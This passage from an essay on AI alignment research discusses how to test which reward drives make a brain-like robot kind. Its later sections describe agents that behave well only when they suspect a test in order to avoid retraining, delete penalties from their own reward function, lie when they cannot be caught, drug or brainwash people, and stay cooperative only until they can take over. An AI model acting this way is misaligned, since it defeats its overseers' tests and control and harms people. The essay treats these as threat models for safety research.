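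*Regulation of substrate utilization and adiposity by Agrp neurons* describes another experiment, done to check that the mice die from not eating. Adults that received liquid food through a stomach tube survived the loss of the neurons and kept gaining weight, though they put on less fat than other mice. The neurons therefore seem to affect how the body uses food as well as how much a mouse eats, which is a reason not to think of them simply as a hunger switch.

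Researchers can also be too quick to credit compensation. AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y (NPY), and injecting it makes rodents eat. Mice bred without NPY still have roughly normal weight, which compensation early in life would explain. Ste Marie, Luquet and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Modulation of neuropeptide Y expression in adult mice does not affect feeding* by changing NPY levels in adults, and feeding did not change. If adults can do without normal NPY levels, we need not assume that the mutant mice rewired as they grew.

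### Has the robot found another reason to help?

A robot that grows up without sympathy may likewise find another reason to help. Suppose that when it returns people's keys, they later hold the lift for it, which speeds up its deliveries. An intact robot might never notice this because it would help anyway, but a robot without sympathy has more to gain from noticing. After a year, it might return keys as often as the intact robot, and comparing the two would suggest that sympathy had never mattered.

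The engineer is more likely to catch this by removing sympathy from a trained robot. Suppose its helping falls from 90 to 15 percent on the first day and climbs back to 80 percent over three months. The slow recovery suggests that the robot has learned a new reason to help. If the lift had already been enough of a reason, helping would have stayed high on the first day, as it does when two drives mask each other's loss.

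The engineer can then stop people from holding the lift for both this robot and an intact one. If only the altered robot stops helping, it had come to depend on the lift in a way the intact robot had not. She could also use a harder test, like the daytime meals, and see whether the robot returns the keys of a visitor who is about to leave the building for good. That visitor will never hold the lift again, so a robot that helps people in order to have the lift held has no motive to return the keys.

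She might freeze the robot's learning as soon as she removes the drive, to prevent compensation. The copy then can't learn about lifts, but it also can't adjust to the disruption caused by the removal, which can be just as misleading.

### When silencing an area disturbs its neighbour

Timothy Otchy and colleagues found that briefly silencing a brain area can disrupt behavior more than destroying it (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, 2015). When they silenced rats' motor cortex, the rats could no longer properly perform learned movements. Yet rats recover the same movements, without retraining, after permanent damage to that area.

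The researchers found the same contradiction in songbirds. Silencing an area called Nif badly disrupted the birds' songs, but birds with permanent damage to Nif recovered their songs within days. Nif sends signals to HVC, an area that helps control singing. Suddenly losing those signals disrupted HVC's activity, and the songs recovered as that activity returned to normal. Apparently HVC could support singing without Nif once it had adjusted. Otchy and colleagues traced the cause only in the birds, so other areas may have taken over from the motor cortex in the rats.

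The same doubt applies to the rats at the shock levers. Muscimol silenced their cingulate cortex within minutes, and their weaker reaction to a neighbour's pain could have come from a disturbance elsewhere in the brain. It would be useful to compare them with rats that had time to recover from permanent cingulate damage.

A lesion can point to the wrong cause even when an engineer switches off exactly the intended drive in a robot's software. Suppose the robot has learned to start a job only when it expects at least 3 points of reward in the next hour. The people in its building are cheerful, so sympathy gives it 2 points an hour whatever it does. Delivering a parcel adds 2 points. Returning lost keys adds 2 points from approval but none from sympathy, because the owner is already cheerful. Either job brings the expected total to 4, so the robot does both.

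Without sympathy, each job is worth only 2 points, and the robot stays where it is. The engineer sees that it has stopped returning keys and concludes that it used to return them out of sympathy, although it did so entirely for approval. She should doubt that conclusion because the robot has also stopped delivering parcels, which it never did out of sympathy.

She can check by replacing sympathy with a constant 2 points, which restores the background the robot is used to but carries no information about how people feel. If the robot goes back to returning keys, the sudden drop in the total had stopped it. (The shuffled recording of sympathy would also work, because it has the same average.) Alternatively, she can let the 3-point threshold readjust while freezing everything else the robot has learned. That would be roughly what happened in the songbirds, and it is much easier to do in software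 than in a brain.

A test right after the removal may pick up a temporary disturbance, while a late test gives the robot time to compensate. The engineer therefore needs results from both times, and ideally from many points in between. If the helping recovers as soon as the threshold adjusts, even without practice, the early loss was probably a temporary disturbance. If it recovers only after many encounters with people, the robot has probably learned something new.

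### Meeting angry people for the first time

Removing a drive can also put a robot in situations it never met in training. For example, a robot without sympathy walks past a man who has fallen on the stairs. He tells his colleagues, and soon people are shouting at the robot and standing in its way. It has hardly ever dealt with angry people, so it might start avoiding everyone, including those whose approval it still wants, and stop helping altogether.

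Sympathy did contribute to the helping here, but indirectly, by keeping people friendly. To test this, the engineer could put an intact robot in the same building after people have turned against the altered one, without letting them tell the two apart. If the intact robot also starts avoiding people, their hostility is enough to explain much of the change. She could also put the altered robot in a simulated building where people stay friendly whatever it does. Neither test is perfect. In the simulation, for example, a capable robot may find it odd that people are still friendly after it fails to help them.

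Switching off a drive can put a robot in situations it has little experience of. An intact robot that usually stops to help rarely learns what happens at the end of a corridor after it has ignored someone. The altered robot gets there often, and may do badly simply because it lacks that experience, even if nobody gets angry at being ignored. Letting the altered robot practise would help, but might give it time to compensate for the missing drive.

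### Feelings the robot has never had

Byrnes worries about another kind of side effect. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he suggests that we read other people's feelings by briefly using the same machinery that produces our own. When the brain registers another person, it stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling the cortex represents in that moment therefore belongs to the other person, and the steering part of the brain can react to it. He calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*, and he is less sure of it than of most of the theory it builds on.

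Removing a drive from an AGI may also remove its ability to recognize that feeling in others, which is why *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* expresses hesitation about leaving out spite altogether. The problem may be easier to see with fear. Suppose an engineer wonders whether her robot helps people because it is afraid of what they might do to it otherwise, so she trains another robot that has never felt fear. The second robot comes across a man stuck halfway up a ladder, too frightened to move. Because it has never felt fear, it doesn't recognize that anything is wrong, and it carries on past him. The engineer might wrongly conclude that the first robot helps out of fear, when the second simply didn't recognize that the man needed help.

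The engineer predicted that a robot that helps out of fear would stop helping once its fear was switched off, and her robot does stop. But it may have helped out of sympathy all along and, without fear, lost the ability to notice when somebody needed help. Yoshida and Man's agents would have the same problem. They learned to read a partner's expression by practising on their own expressions, so an agent whose energy never ran low would have had no practice reading a hungry face.

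Removing fear after training is a partial solution, because by then the robot has learned what fear is like. The engineer could compare a robot that never had fear with one that lost it later. If only the first ignores the man on the ladder, fear was probably necessary for learning to recognise fear in others rather than for wanting to help them. This comparison is weaker if the second robot's ability to recognise fear fades with time, so she should test that robot soon after the removal.

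She could also give the robot another way to recognise fear, by finding and labelling the concept of fear it has formed from watching people. If a fearless robot with this label helps the man down, the one without it failed to help because it didn't recognise his fear. She should check the estimate of his feelings that the reward function receives. Asking the robot what he is feeling wouldn't be enough, because it might give the right word without that information reaching its reward function.

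### No transistor is for Donkey Kong

An experimenter can avoid all these side effects and still be wrong about what the part she removed does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, on a simulation of an old computer chip with about 3,500 transistors. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time to see which games would still start.

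Removing a transistor made no difference in a little under half of cases and stopped all three games in about as many, but some removals stopped only one game. The transistors help with basic operations such as adding numbers, and a game fails if it depends on an operation that the missing transistor supports. A neuroscientist who found a neuron whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong might have called it the Donkey Kong neuron, but Jonas and Kording could see that this would be wrong because they knew how the chip works.

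Even a double dissociation can point to the wrong cause. Disabling one transistor can stop Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and disabling another can do the reverse. This shows that the two games depend on partly different transistors, but not that either transistor has a function specific to one game.

There are reasonable objections to treating the chip as a stand-in for a brain. Removing one transistor is more like killing a single neuron than damaging a region, and disabling the entire adding circuit would have given a clearer result. The games are also a crude test, because a neuroscientist studying arithmetic would give the chip sums to do and might soon find out which parts do the adding. Brain regions may also be more specialised than the parts of a chip designed to run any program.

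These objections matter for designing a lesion study, but they don't justify the inference from "this game needs this part" to "this part is for this game". An experimenter can choose larger parts and better tasks only if she already has some idea of how the system divides up its work. She can look that up for a chip, but she has to guess for a brain or for what a brain-like agent has learned.

A robot's drives are bigger and more meaningful units than transistors, but switching one off can lead to the same mistake. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes suggests that his own honesty grew partly out of a dislike of being confused. He enjoys understanding things, so he admires people who care about getting things right. He wants to be like them, so he takes pride in being honest and clear himself. He says he is unsure of some of the details.

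Suppose a robot's honesty develops in the same way. If the engineer trains a robot without the dislike of confusion, it might grow up kind but dishonest. She could easily conclude from this that the dislike of confusion is the honesty drive, and make it much stronger in her next robot. But Byrnes points out that any agent with goals, including a liar, will try to avoid confusion because it gets in the way. In his account, the dislike of confusion leads to honesty only when the robot also has Approval Reward and the right people to admire.

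The engineer can test Byrnes's explanation by changing what the robot enjoys. Suppose she replaces its dislike of confusion with an innate love of maps. If Byrnes is right, the robot will admire people who know about maps and become proud of knowing about them too. If it becomes honest instead, his explanation is wrong. She should also test a robot that dislikes confusion but lacks Approval Reward. If his explanation is right, that robot will be curious but take no particular pride in telling the truth.

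Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods of analysis on systems that people already understand. Similarly, the engineer could build simple robots whose reasons for helping she knows, and have a colleague who doesn't know them try to identify the reasons by removing drives. If the colleague often gets them wrong, the engineer has little reason to trust the method on a more complicated robot. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, since there are fewer ways to be wrong about a simple robot.

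### A reward that cancels itself out

Removing a drive may have no effect on a robot's final behaviour even though the robot received plenty of reward from it and nothing took its place. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) described the reason in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were looking for a way to give a learning agent extra hints without changing what it should ultimately do. Their solution was to add a reward of the form

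$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation before an action, $s'$ is the situation after it, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$ gives every situation a score called its *potential*.

Suppose the engineer writes the robot's sympathy in this form. The woman's situation has a potential of 0 while her keys are missing and 10 once she has them, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. When the robot finds the keys, it receives $0.9\times10-0=9$ points. That looks like a strong reason to help. But at every later step, while she still has her keys, it receives $0.9\times10-10=-1$. Counting each step for 10 percent less than the one before, those later losses add up to

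$$-\big(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots\big)=-9$$

The total is zero, the same as the robot would get from sympathy if it never helped her. The subtraction is needed because a robot that got 9 points whenever it returned somebody's keys could keep earning points by stealing them and giving them back.

The same thing happens with any potential, as long as it stays within limits and the process goes on forever. Adding up the extra rewards gives

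$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on where the robot starts, so nothing it does can change it. The best behaviour with the extra reward is therefore also the best behaviour without it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an extra reward of any other form will change the best behaviour in at least some environments.

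The extra reward can still make a big difference to learning. Suppose helping is worthwhile because it earns approval much later. The 9 points give the robot an early reason to try helping, which lets it discover the approval. With invented numbers, the robot might help in 80 percent of scenes after a thousand attempts, compared with 15 percent for a robot without the sympathy term, while both reach 90 percent after a hundred thousand. An engineer who stops early will conclude that sympathy is very important, while one who waits will conclude that it is useless, because sympathy only helped the robot discover sooner the approval that makes helping worthwhile.

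Yoshida and Man's reward, which was proportional to $D_t-D_{t+1}$, came close to this form. Their discount factor was 0.99, so if they had used $D_t-0.99\,D_{t+1}$ and the episodes had never ended, the total discounted reward would have been the same whatever the agent did. A perfect planner would have had no reason to feed its partner, or even itself. Leaving out the factor of 0.99 adds a small penalty for every step that either agent spends hungry. The episodes also end when the Partner starves, and the rewards cancel only if the potential counts as zero at the end.

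Several of the usual checks fail to reveal a reward that cancels out. The reward log shows large amounts of sympathy reward arriving at the right moments. Doubling the weight doesn't change the final helping rate, but the same would be true of an irrelevant drive. The engineer's best check is to see whether she can write the reward formula as a discounted change in some potential. She can also reward the robot for how happy the woman is at each step instead of for the change in her happiness. If that robot ends up helping when the original didn't, the form of the original reward was hiding the effect of caring about the woman's happiness.

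The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour, which a real robot may never reach. A brain-like agent could also acquire new desires as it learns, such as wanting to reunite people with their keys, and the theorem doesn't rule out two robots with equally good long-term plans acquiring different desires. By Byrnes's account, such desires should fade if they stop predicting reward, but the engineer may finish her experiment before they fade.

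### Which checks catch which mistakes

| Threat | Does it arise in software? | Control that can detect it | What may remain undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compensation** | Yes, whenever the robot can learn without the drive | Remove the drive from a trained robot, measure from the first day, and test where the suspected replacement can't work | A replacement that works in every test |
| **Disturbance of other parts** | Yes, if they rely on the usual amount of reward | Replace the drive with its average, or let thresholds readjust while other learning stays frozen | A part that relies on the drive's timing as well as its average |
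| **Unfamiliar situations** | Yes, because the altered robot acts differently and people react to it | Put an intact robot in the same situations | Situations that an intact robot would never get into |
| **Loss of the ability to read a feeling** | Yes, if the robot learns to read others from its own feelings | Remove the emotion after training, or supply a labelled concept of it | Subtle errors in the labels |
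| **Wrong job for the missing part** | Yes, even when the cut has no side effects | Change what the drive responds to, and try the method on robots with known motives | An explanation nobody has thought of |
| **Reward that cancels out** | Yes, if it has the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ | Read the formula, and compare speed of learning as well as final behaviour | Desires the robot picked up while learning |

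## Would a result carry over to a more capable agent?

Suppose the engineer has removed sympathy from a robot with modest abilities, run all the controls and shown that the robot helps people because it wants them to be happy. Her company now plans to give the same reward function to a much more capable robot. The finding may not hold for the new robot, which will have options the old one never had, more power over the people around it and a better understanding of what the engineer is doing.

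Human kindness may not carry over either. A commenter on Byrnes's essay *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) suggested that some people do good partly because they are limited, for example in intelligence. An engineer could build similar limits into an AI, but someone else would copy the design and remove them.

### Honesty when nobody can catch the robot

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes a dialogue about power between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist thinks that Approval Reward makes people cooperate because they have roughly equal power and can catch and shame each other, and that a far more powerful AGI could invent lies nobody would ever detect. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

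The optimist answers that approval also leads to pride, which doesn't need a real audience. Some people try to live up to what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. (The pessimist objects that some people write fan fiction in which the character compliments them.)

In his essay on approval-directed agents, Byrnes explains how pride could restrain someone. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But while considering the plan, Alex imagines Hugh's reaction to it. The imagined Hugh is appalled, so the plan feels bad. Byrnes thinks some people stick to their principles even when they are confident that nobody would find out if they broke them, or that the people they care about most will despise them for keeping them.

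To see why this matters for an ablation, suppose a lie would gain a robot 1 point and getting caught would cost it 50. The robot puts the chance of getting caught at $p$, and thinking of itself as a liar costs it $h$ points. It lies if

$$1 > 50p + h$$

A robot that only fears exposure has $h = 0$ and lies when the chance of discovery, $p$, is below 2 percent. A proud robot with $h = 2$ never tells this lie. If $p$ is at least 5 percent in every test, both robots look equally honest.

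Removing Approval Reward doesn't distinguish the two robots either. Both the fear of exposure and the pride come from Approval Reward, so without it both robots lie whenever lying would benefit them. The engineer could correctly conclude that Approval Reward keeps her robot honest and still not know whether it would stay honest with more power.

She therefore needs to vary the robot's power as well as its drives. In a simulated building, she could give the robot control over the camera recordings, then over who works there, and finally over its off switch, and check at each step whether it still reports its mistakes. A robot that only fears exposure should abruptly stop doing so at some point. She should also raise the stakes, because a large enough gain may outweigh pride. If the lie gained 3 points instead of 1, the proud robot would also lie when $p$ was below 2 percent.

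Byrnes concludes that pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in some setups. An AGI that wants Hugh's approval may find it easier to learn to seem honest than to be honest, because Hugh reacts to how it comes across. Byrnes is more hopeful about pride that grows out of something the agent already enjoys. He thinks his own honesty developed in a similar way, out of a dislike of confusion.

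An imagined Hugh also can't judge a plan that the real Hugh wouldn't understand. A capable robot might refuse to tell a plain lie but mislead people with a true statistic, because it has never pictured anyone objecting to that. The engineer should test for both kinds of deception. The commenter on Byrnes's essay raised the related problem that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he wasn't offering a plan for AGI, only studying how this motive works in people.

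A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 notes proposed relying instead on making an AI so averse to risk that it prefers a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that such an AI might also prefer telling people what they want to hear, since flattery is a safe way to get paid.

### How much sympathy is too much?

The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue argues that there must be a workable strength of Sympathy Reward between one too weak to do anything and one so strong that the AGI forces pleasure on people. The pessimist accepts this argument but says it isn't conclusive. A small calculation shows how it could fail.

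In the earlier example, finding the woman's keys was worth $10\,w_S$ points to the robot and the delay cost it 4. Now suppose it could slip her a drug instead. The drug takes just as long but makes her happier by $H$ points, and imagining what people would think of this costs the robot 60 points. The robot chooses the largest of

$$\text{keys: } 10\,w_S-4 \qquad \text{drug: } H\,w_S-64 \qquad \text{walking on: } 0$$

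| Happiness from the drug ($H$) | Finds the keys if $w_S$ is | Drugs her if $w_S$ is |
|---|---|---|
| **No drug available** | above 0.4 | – |
| **100** | between 0.4 and 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| **130** | between 0.4 and 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| **160** | never | above 0.4 |
| **1,000** | never | above 0.064 |

The range of workable weights shrinks as the robot finds stronger drugs, and disappears when they can produce 160 points of happiness. A robot with a weight of 0.5 finds the keys every time until it can produce more than 130 points, and then starts drugging people. An ablation on the less capable version would have correctly shown that sympathy made it helpful, but the same sympathy makes the more capable version dangerous.

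The range can reopen if the disapproval grows too. At 1,000 points of happiness, the thought of other people's disapproval would have to subtract more than 396 points. Alternatively, the engineer could cap the reward function's happiness score at 100 points, which would keep the range between 0.4 and 0.67 however strong the drug was. But a cap wouldn't ensure that the function was measuring happiness. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes points out that whatever maximises the output of a learned classifier tends to be bizarre. A robot that measured happiness with such a classifier might put people into a state that scored as bliss but wasn't bliss.

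To find the limits of the range, the engineer can add to the simulated building an unwanted way of making people happy, such as drugging them, then vary both the method's strength and $w_S$. She should look for the point at which the robot switches from one kind of action to another. A graph of average happiness in the building would not show this switch, because drugging people would also raise the average.

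The switch could also be gradual. Byrnes's pessimist worries that an AGI that wants everyone blissful but also respects social norms would slowly change the norms. This resembles what AI safety researchers call the *nearest unblocked strategy*, in which an agent that can't take one route to its goal takes the closest one still open. The optimist thinks an AGI that cares about its own character would notice the pattern and object. The pessimist replies that human culture has drifted with little forethought, and the optimist answers that a single very capable AGI could plan ahead as a whole culture can't. Byrnes thinks the problem is solvable in principle but could still occur in practice.

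An engineer could test for this by simulating several years in which people's norms respond to what the robot does. Each month, the robot could offer the staff a slightly stronger mood-lifter. If the robot rejects the whole plan when somebody describes it but carries it out one month at a time, its respect for norms isn't much protection.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for an easier standard, under which an AI's motives needn't closely resemble ours as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. An engineer could then concentrate on those situations instead of trying to show that the robot would be kind everywhere. But the essay admits that this doesn't fully answer the worry about unblocked strategies. And with the mood-lifter, no single month looks like a dangerous situation.

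### Who counts as a person?

A drive that caused all the helping in earlier tests can be intact and still never activate in a new job. Suppose the less capable robot meets thirty people a day, while its successor plans work for three thousand people from a spreadsheet, without seeing their faces or hearing their voices. If a row of numbers doesn't register as a person, $g$ in Byrnes's circuit stays at 0, and the successor may cut somebody's lunch break without feeling any sympathy.

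Removing sympathy from the successor would change nothing, and the engineer might conclude that more capable robots don't need it. But the reward log would show that the drive had never been active. She could then add a photograph and a short voice recording beside each person's row. If the robot with sympathy becomes more considerate and the one without it doesn't, the drive still works but previously had nothing to trigger it.

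Byrnes thinks the innate detectors for faces and voices reliably lead people to care about their families and not about bacteria, though people disagree about flies. The detectors can also respond to the wrong target. Chapter 13 of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes goslings that imprint on boots and boxes if their mother isn't there. Those goslings have a working drive to follow something, and removing it would stop them from following the boot or box.

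The category can change while the drive stays the same. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or because their friends do. Byrnes speculates that realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East before a cultural change around 1300–800 BC, which would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues. An AGI could change its mind about who matters just by thinking about philosophy, so the engineer should repeat her tests after the robot has read and thought a lot about minds.

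Sympathy that extends to too many things is also a problem. *Social drives 1* gives the example of Blake Lemoine, who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA out of what Byrnes considers misplaced sympathy. A robot in a building with twenty people and two thousand sad-looking chatbots might neglect the people. Its sympathy would still be causing its behaviour, so the ablation result would look reassuring if the engineer counted every act of help. The engineer should count help to people separately.

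An agent can also seek approval from the wrong group. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay about approval asked what would happen if an AI came to want the approval of its own copies instead of people's. A robot tested alone would never have to choose between the two, so the engineer could have several copies work together on jobs where the copies praise one choice and the staff praise another.

Byrnes would make the detectors respond to people but not to animals. Most people want animals to be treated well when this requires no sacrifice, so he expects an AGI that cares about people to treat animals well for people's sake.

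### A robot that suspects a test

A less capable robot probably doesn't know that engineers remove drives from robots, but a more capable one might work this out and behave well to avoid being changed. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, Byrnes argues that an agent needs no special malice to do this. Just as someone who expects rain brings an umbrella, an agent that expects people to shut it down may plan ahead, for instance by convincing them that it is on their side.

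Suppose a robot without either social drive finds the woman on the steps. It counts helping her as a loss of 4 points. If the scene is a test and the robot fails, the engineer will retrain it, which it counts as a loss of 20 points. The robot will therefore help her if it thinks the chance of a test is above 20 percent, since $20 \times 0.2 = 4$. This means it may help even when it is fairly sure the scene is real.

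This would ruin the comparison between the four robots, because all of them would help. The engineer might take this as evidence that the robots' kindness doesn't depend on their social drives, when two different motives had produced the same behaviour. The engineer can best detect this problem by looking at the robot with both drives off. If that robot helps about as often as the intact one, and helping doesn't benefit it in any other way, it may suspect that it is being tested.

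To check, she could vary how obvious the test is, for example by telling some of the robots that they are in a simulation and that she is watching. If the robots without social drives help much more often when they know, their helping is strategic. If they help just as often either way, they may have suspected a test from the start, so she also needs more realistic scenes. A robot reset to an earlier copy won't remember previous tests, but it could still guess that engineers run them.

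Language models have sometimes remarked during a safety test that they seemed to be in one. This is only indirect evidence about a brain-like agent. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, whereas a brain-like agent would choose actions for their results. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) A commenter objected that developers increasingly train language models with reinforcement learning, and that this should make Byrnes less sure. If anything, an agent that chooses actions for their results would have more to gain from spotting a test than a language model does.

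A capable robot might also edit its own reward function. Suppose the function penalises the robot for frightening children, but no child has ever entered the building. The penalty has never been triggered, so it has had no effect on what the robot wants. Byrnes points out that a smart enough agent may permanently delete the penalty. If a school visits the following week, the robot can no longer learn from it.

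In the modest robot, removing the penalty would make no difference, so an engineer who ablated it might conclude that she could safely leave it out. She should first check the log to see whether a component has ever fired, and set up situations in which it should. With a more capable robot, she also has to check before and after every test that the "intact" version still has all its drives.

### The robots with no social drives

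The experiment requires the engineer to build dangerous agents. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI without social drives to lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefits it, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. He reasons that an agent capable of founding a company or inventing a new science can't be choosing its actions at random. A brain-like agent would search for actions that lead to the results it wants, and that search wouldn't rule out hurting people unless something in the agent's motives did.

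Byrnes imagines an opponent who points out that almost all the minds we know, human or artificial, aren't ruthless. He answers that evolution gave humans social instincts and that language models imitate humans. The robot with both drives off would neither have those instincts nor imitate humans. Even the near absence of one drive may matter, since Byrnes thinks some psychopaths have almost no desire for others to like or admire them.

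Highly capable robots missing only one drive would be dangerous too. A robot with only the sympathy drive might force pleasure on people, and one with only the approval drive might brainwash people into admiring it. The intact robot could also be dangerous, since nobody knows whether the two drives together would be enough to make it safe. The engineer would therefore have to worry about all 160 robots, forty in each of the four groups.

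Selfish AGIs might not look dangerous at first. Byrnes accepts that they would initially benefit from being kind and cooperative, but he expects this to end once they could take over. An engineer who removed both social drives and saw a polite, productive robot might wrongly conclude that the drives were unnecessary, because the robot might stay polite only as long as it needed people.

### Small robots in sealed worlds

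The obvious precaution is to use weak agents that can't affect anything outside a simulation, so they can be ruthless without hurting anyone. Byrnes describes a program that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board and learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed and lost. The program had no model of a world outside the board. Programmers can fix such exploits as they turn up.

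Optimists argue for starting small because they expect weak AIs to be too incompetent to hide their bad behaviour, so people could find and fix it early. Byrnes is willing to suppose that people would find it, but he doubts they could fix it. Researchers have studied ruthless reinforcement learners for decades and still don't know how to make a capable one kind. He thinks it is worth working out how to test AIs for deception, but that detecting a danger doesn't give people a way to stop it.

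This criticism applies less to drive ablation than to a simple test of whether an agent is safe. The engineer wants to learn which reward components make an agent kind, which is the knowledge Byrnes says is missing. But a small agent can help only if the failure she worries about could occur in its world. If a simulated robot has no way to drug anyone, its behaviour doesn't show whether it would if it could.

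Fortunately, an agent can have a lot of power in its own world without being clever. Yoshida and Man's Possessor controlled all the food in its tiny world, so nobody could punish it, and sympathy still worked. But the Possessor couldn't fake the Partner's energy, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have preferred to. An engineer could add a button that did this and see whether the Possessor still shared the food.

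Isolation becomes harder as the agents get more capable. An engineer could raise a robot in a sealed simulation where it never learns that it is an AI. If it learned sympathy from YouTube videos, however, it would also learn from them about AI companies and their tests. The engineer could screen the videos, but the robot might then know too little about real people for the result to apply to them.

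The engineer may also have very little time. In the scenario Byrnes plans for, one group already has a brain-like AGI, and others are probably a few months to two years behind. He assumes such an AGI would need much less computing power than most people expect, so she could train her 160 robots quickly, but so could her competitors train theirs.

A reasonable compromise is to increase ability in small steps and predict each result in advance. She could use experiments on a weak robot to estimate how much it values people's happiness and their approval, then calculate when the next robot will start drugging people. If she predicts 130 points and it starts at about 130, she has some evidence that she understands its motives. If it starts at 60, she shouldn't build the one after that.
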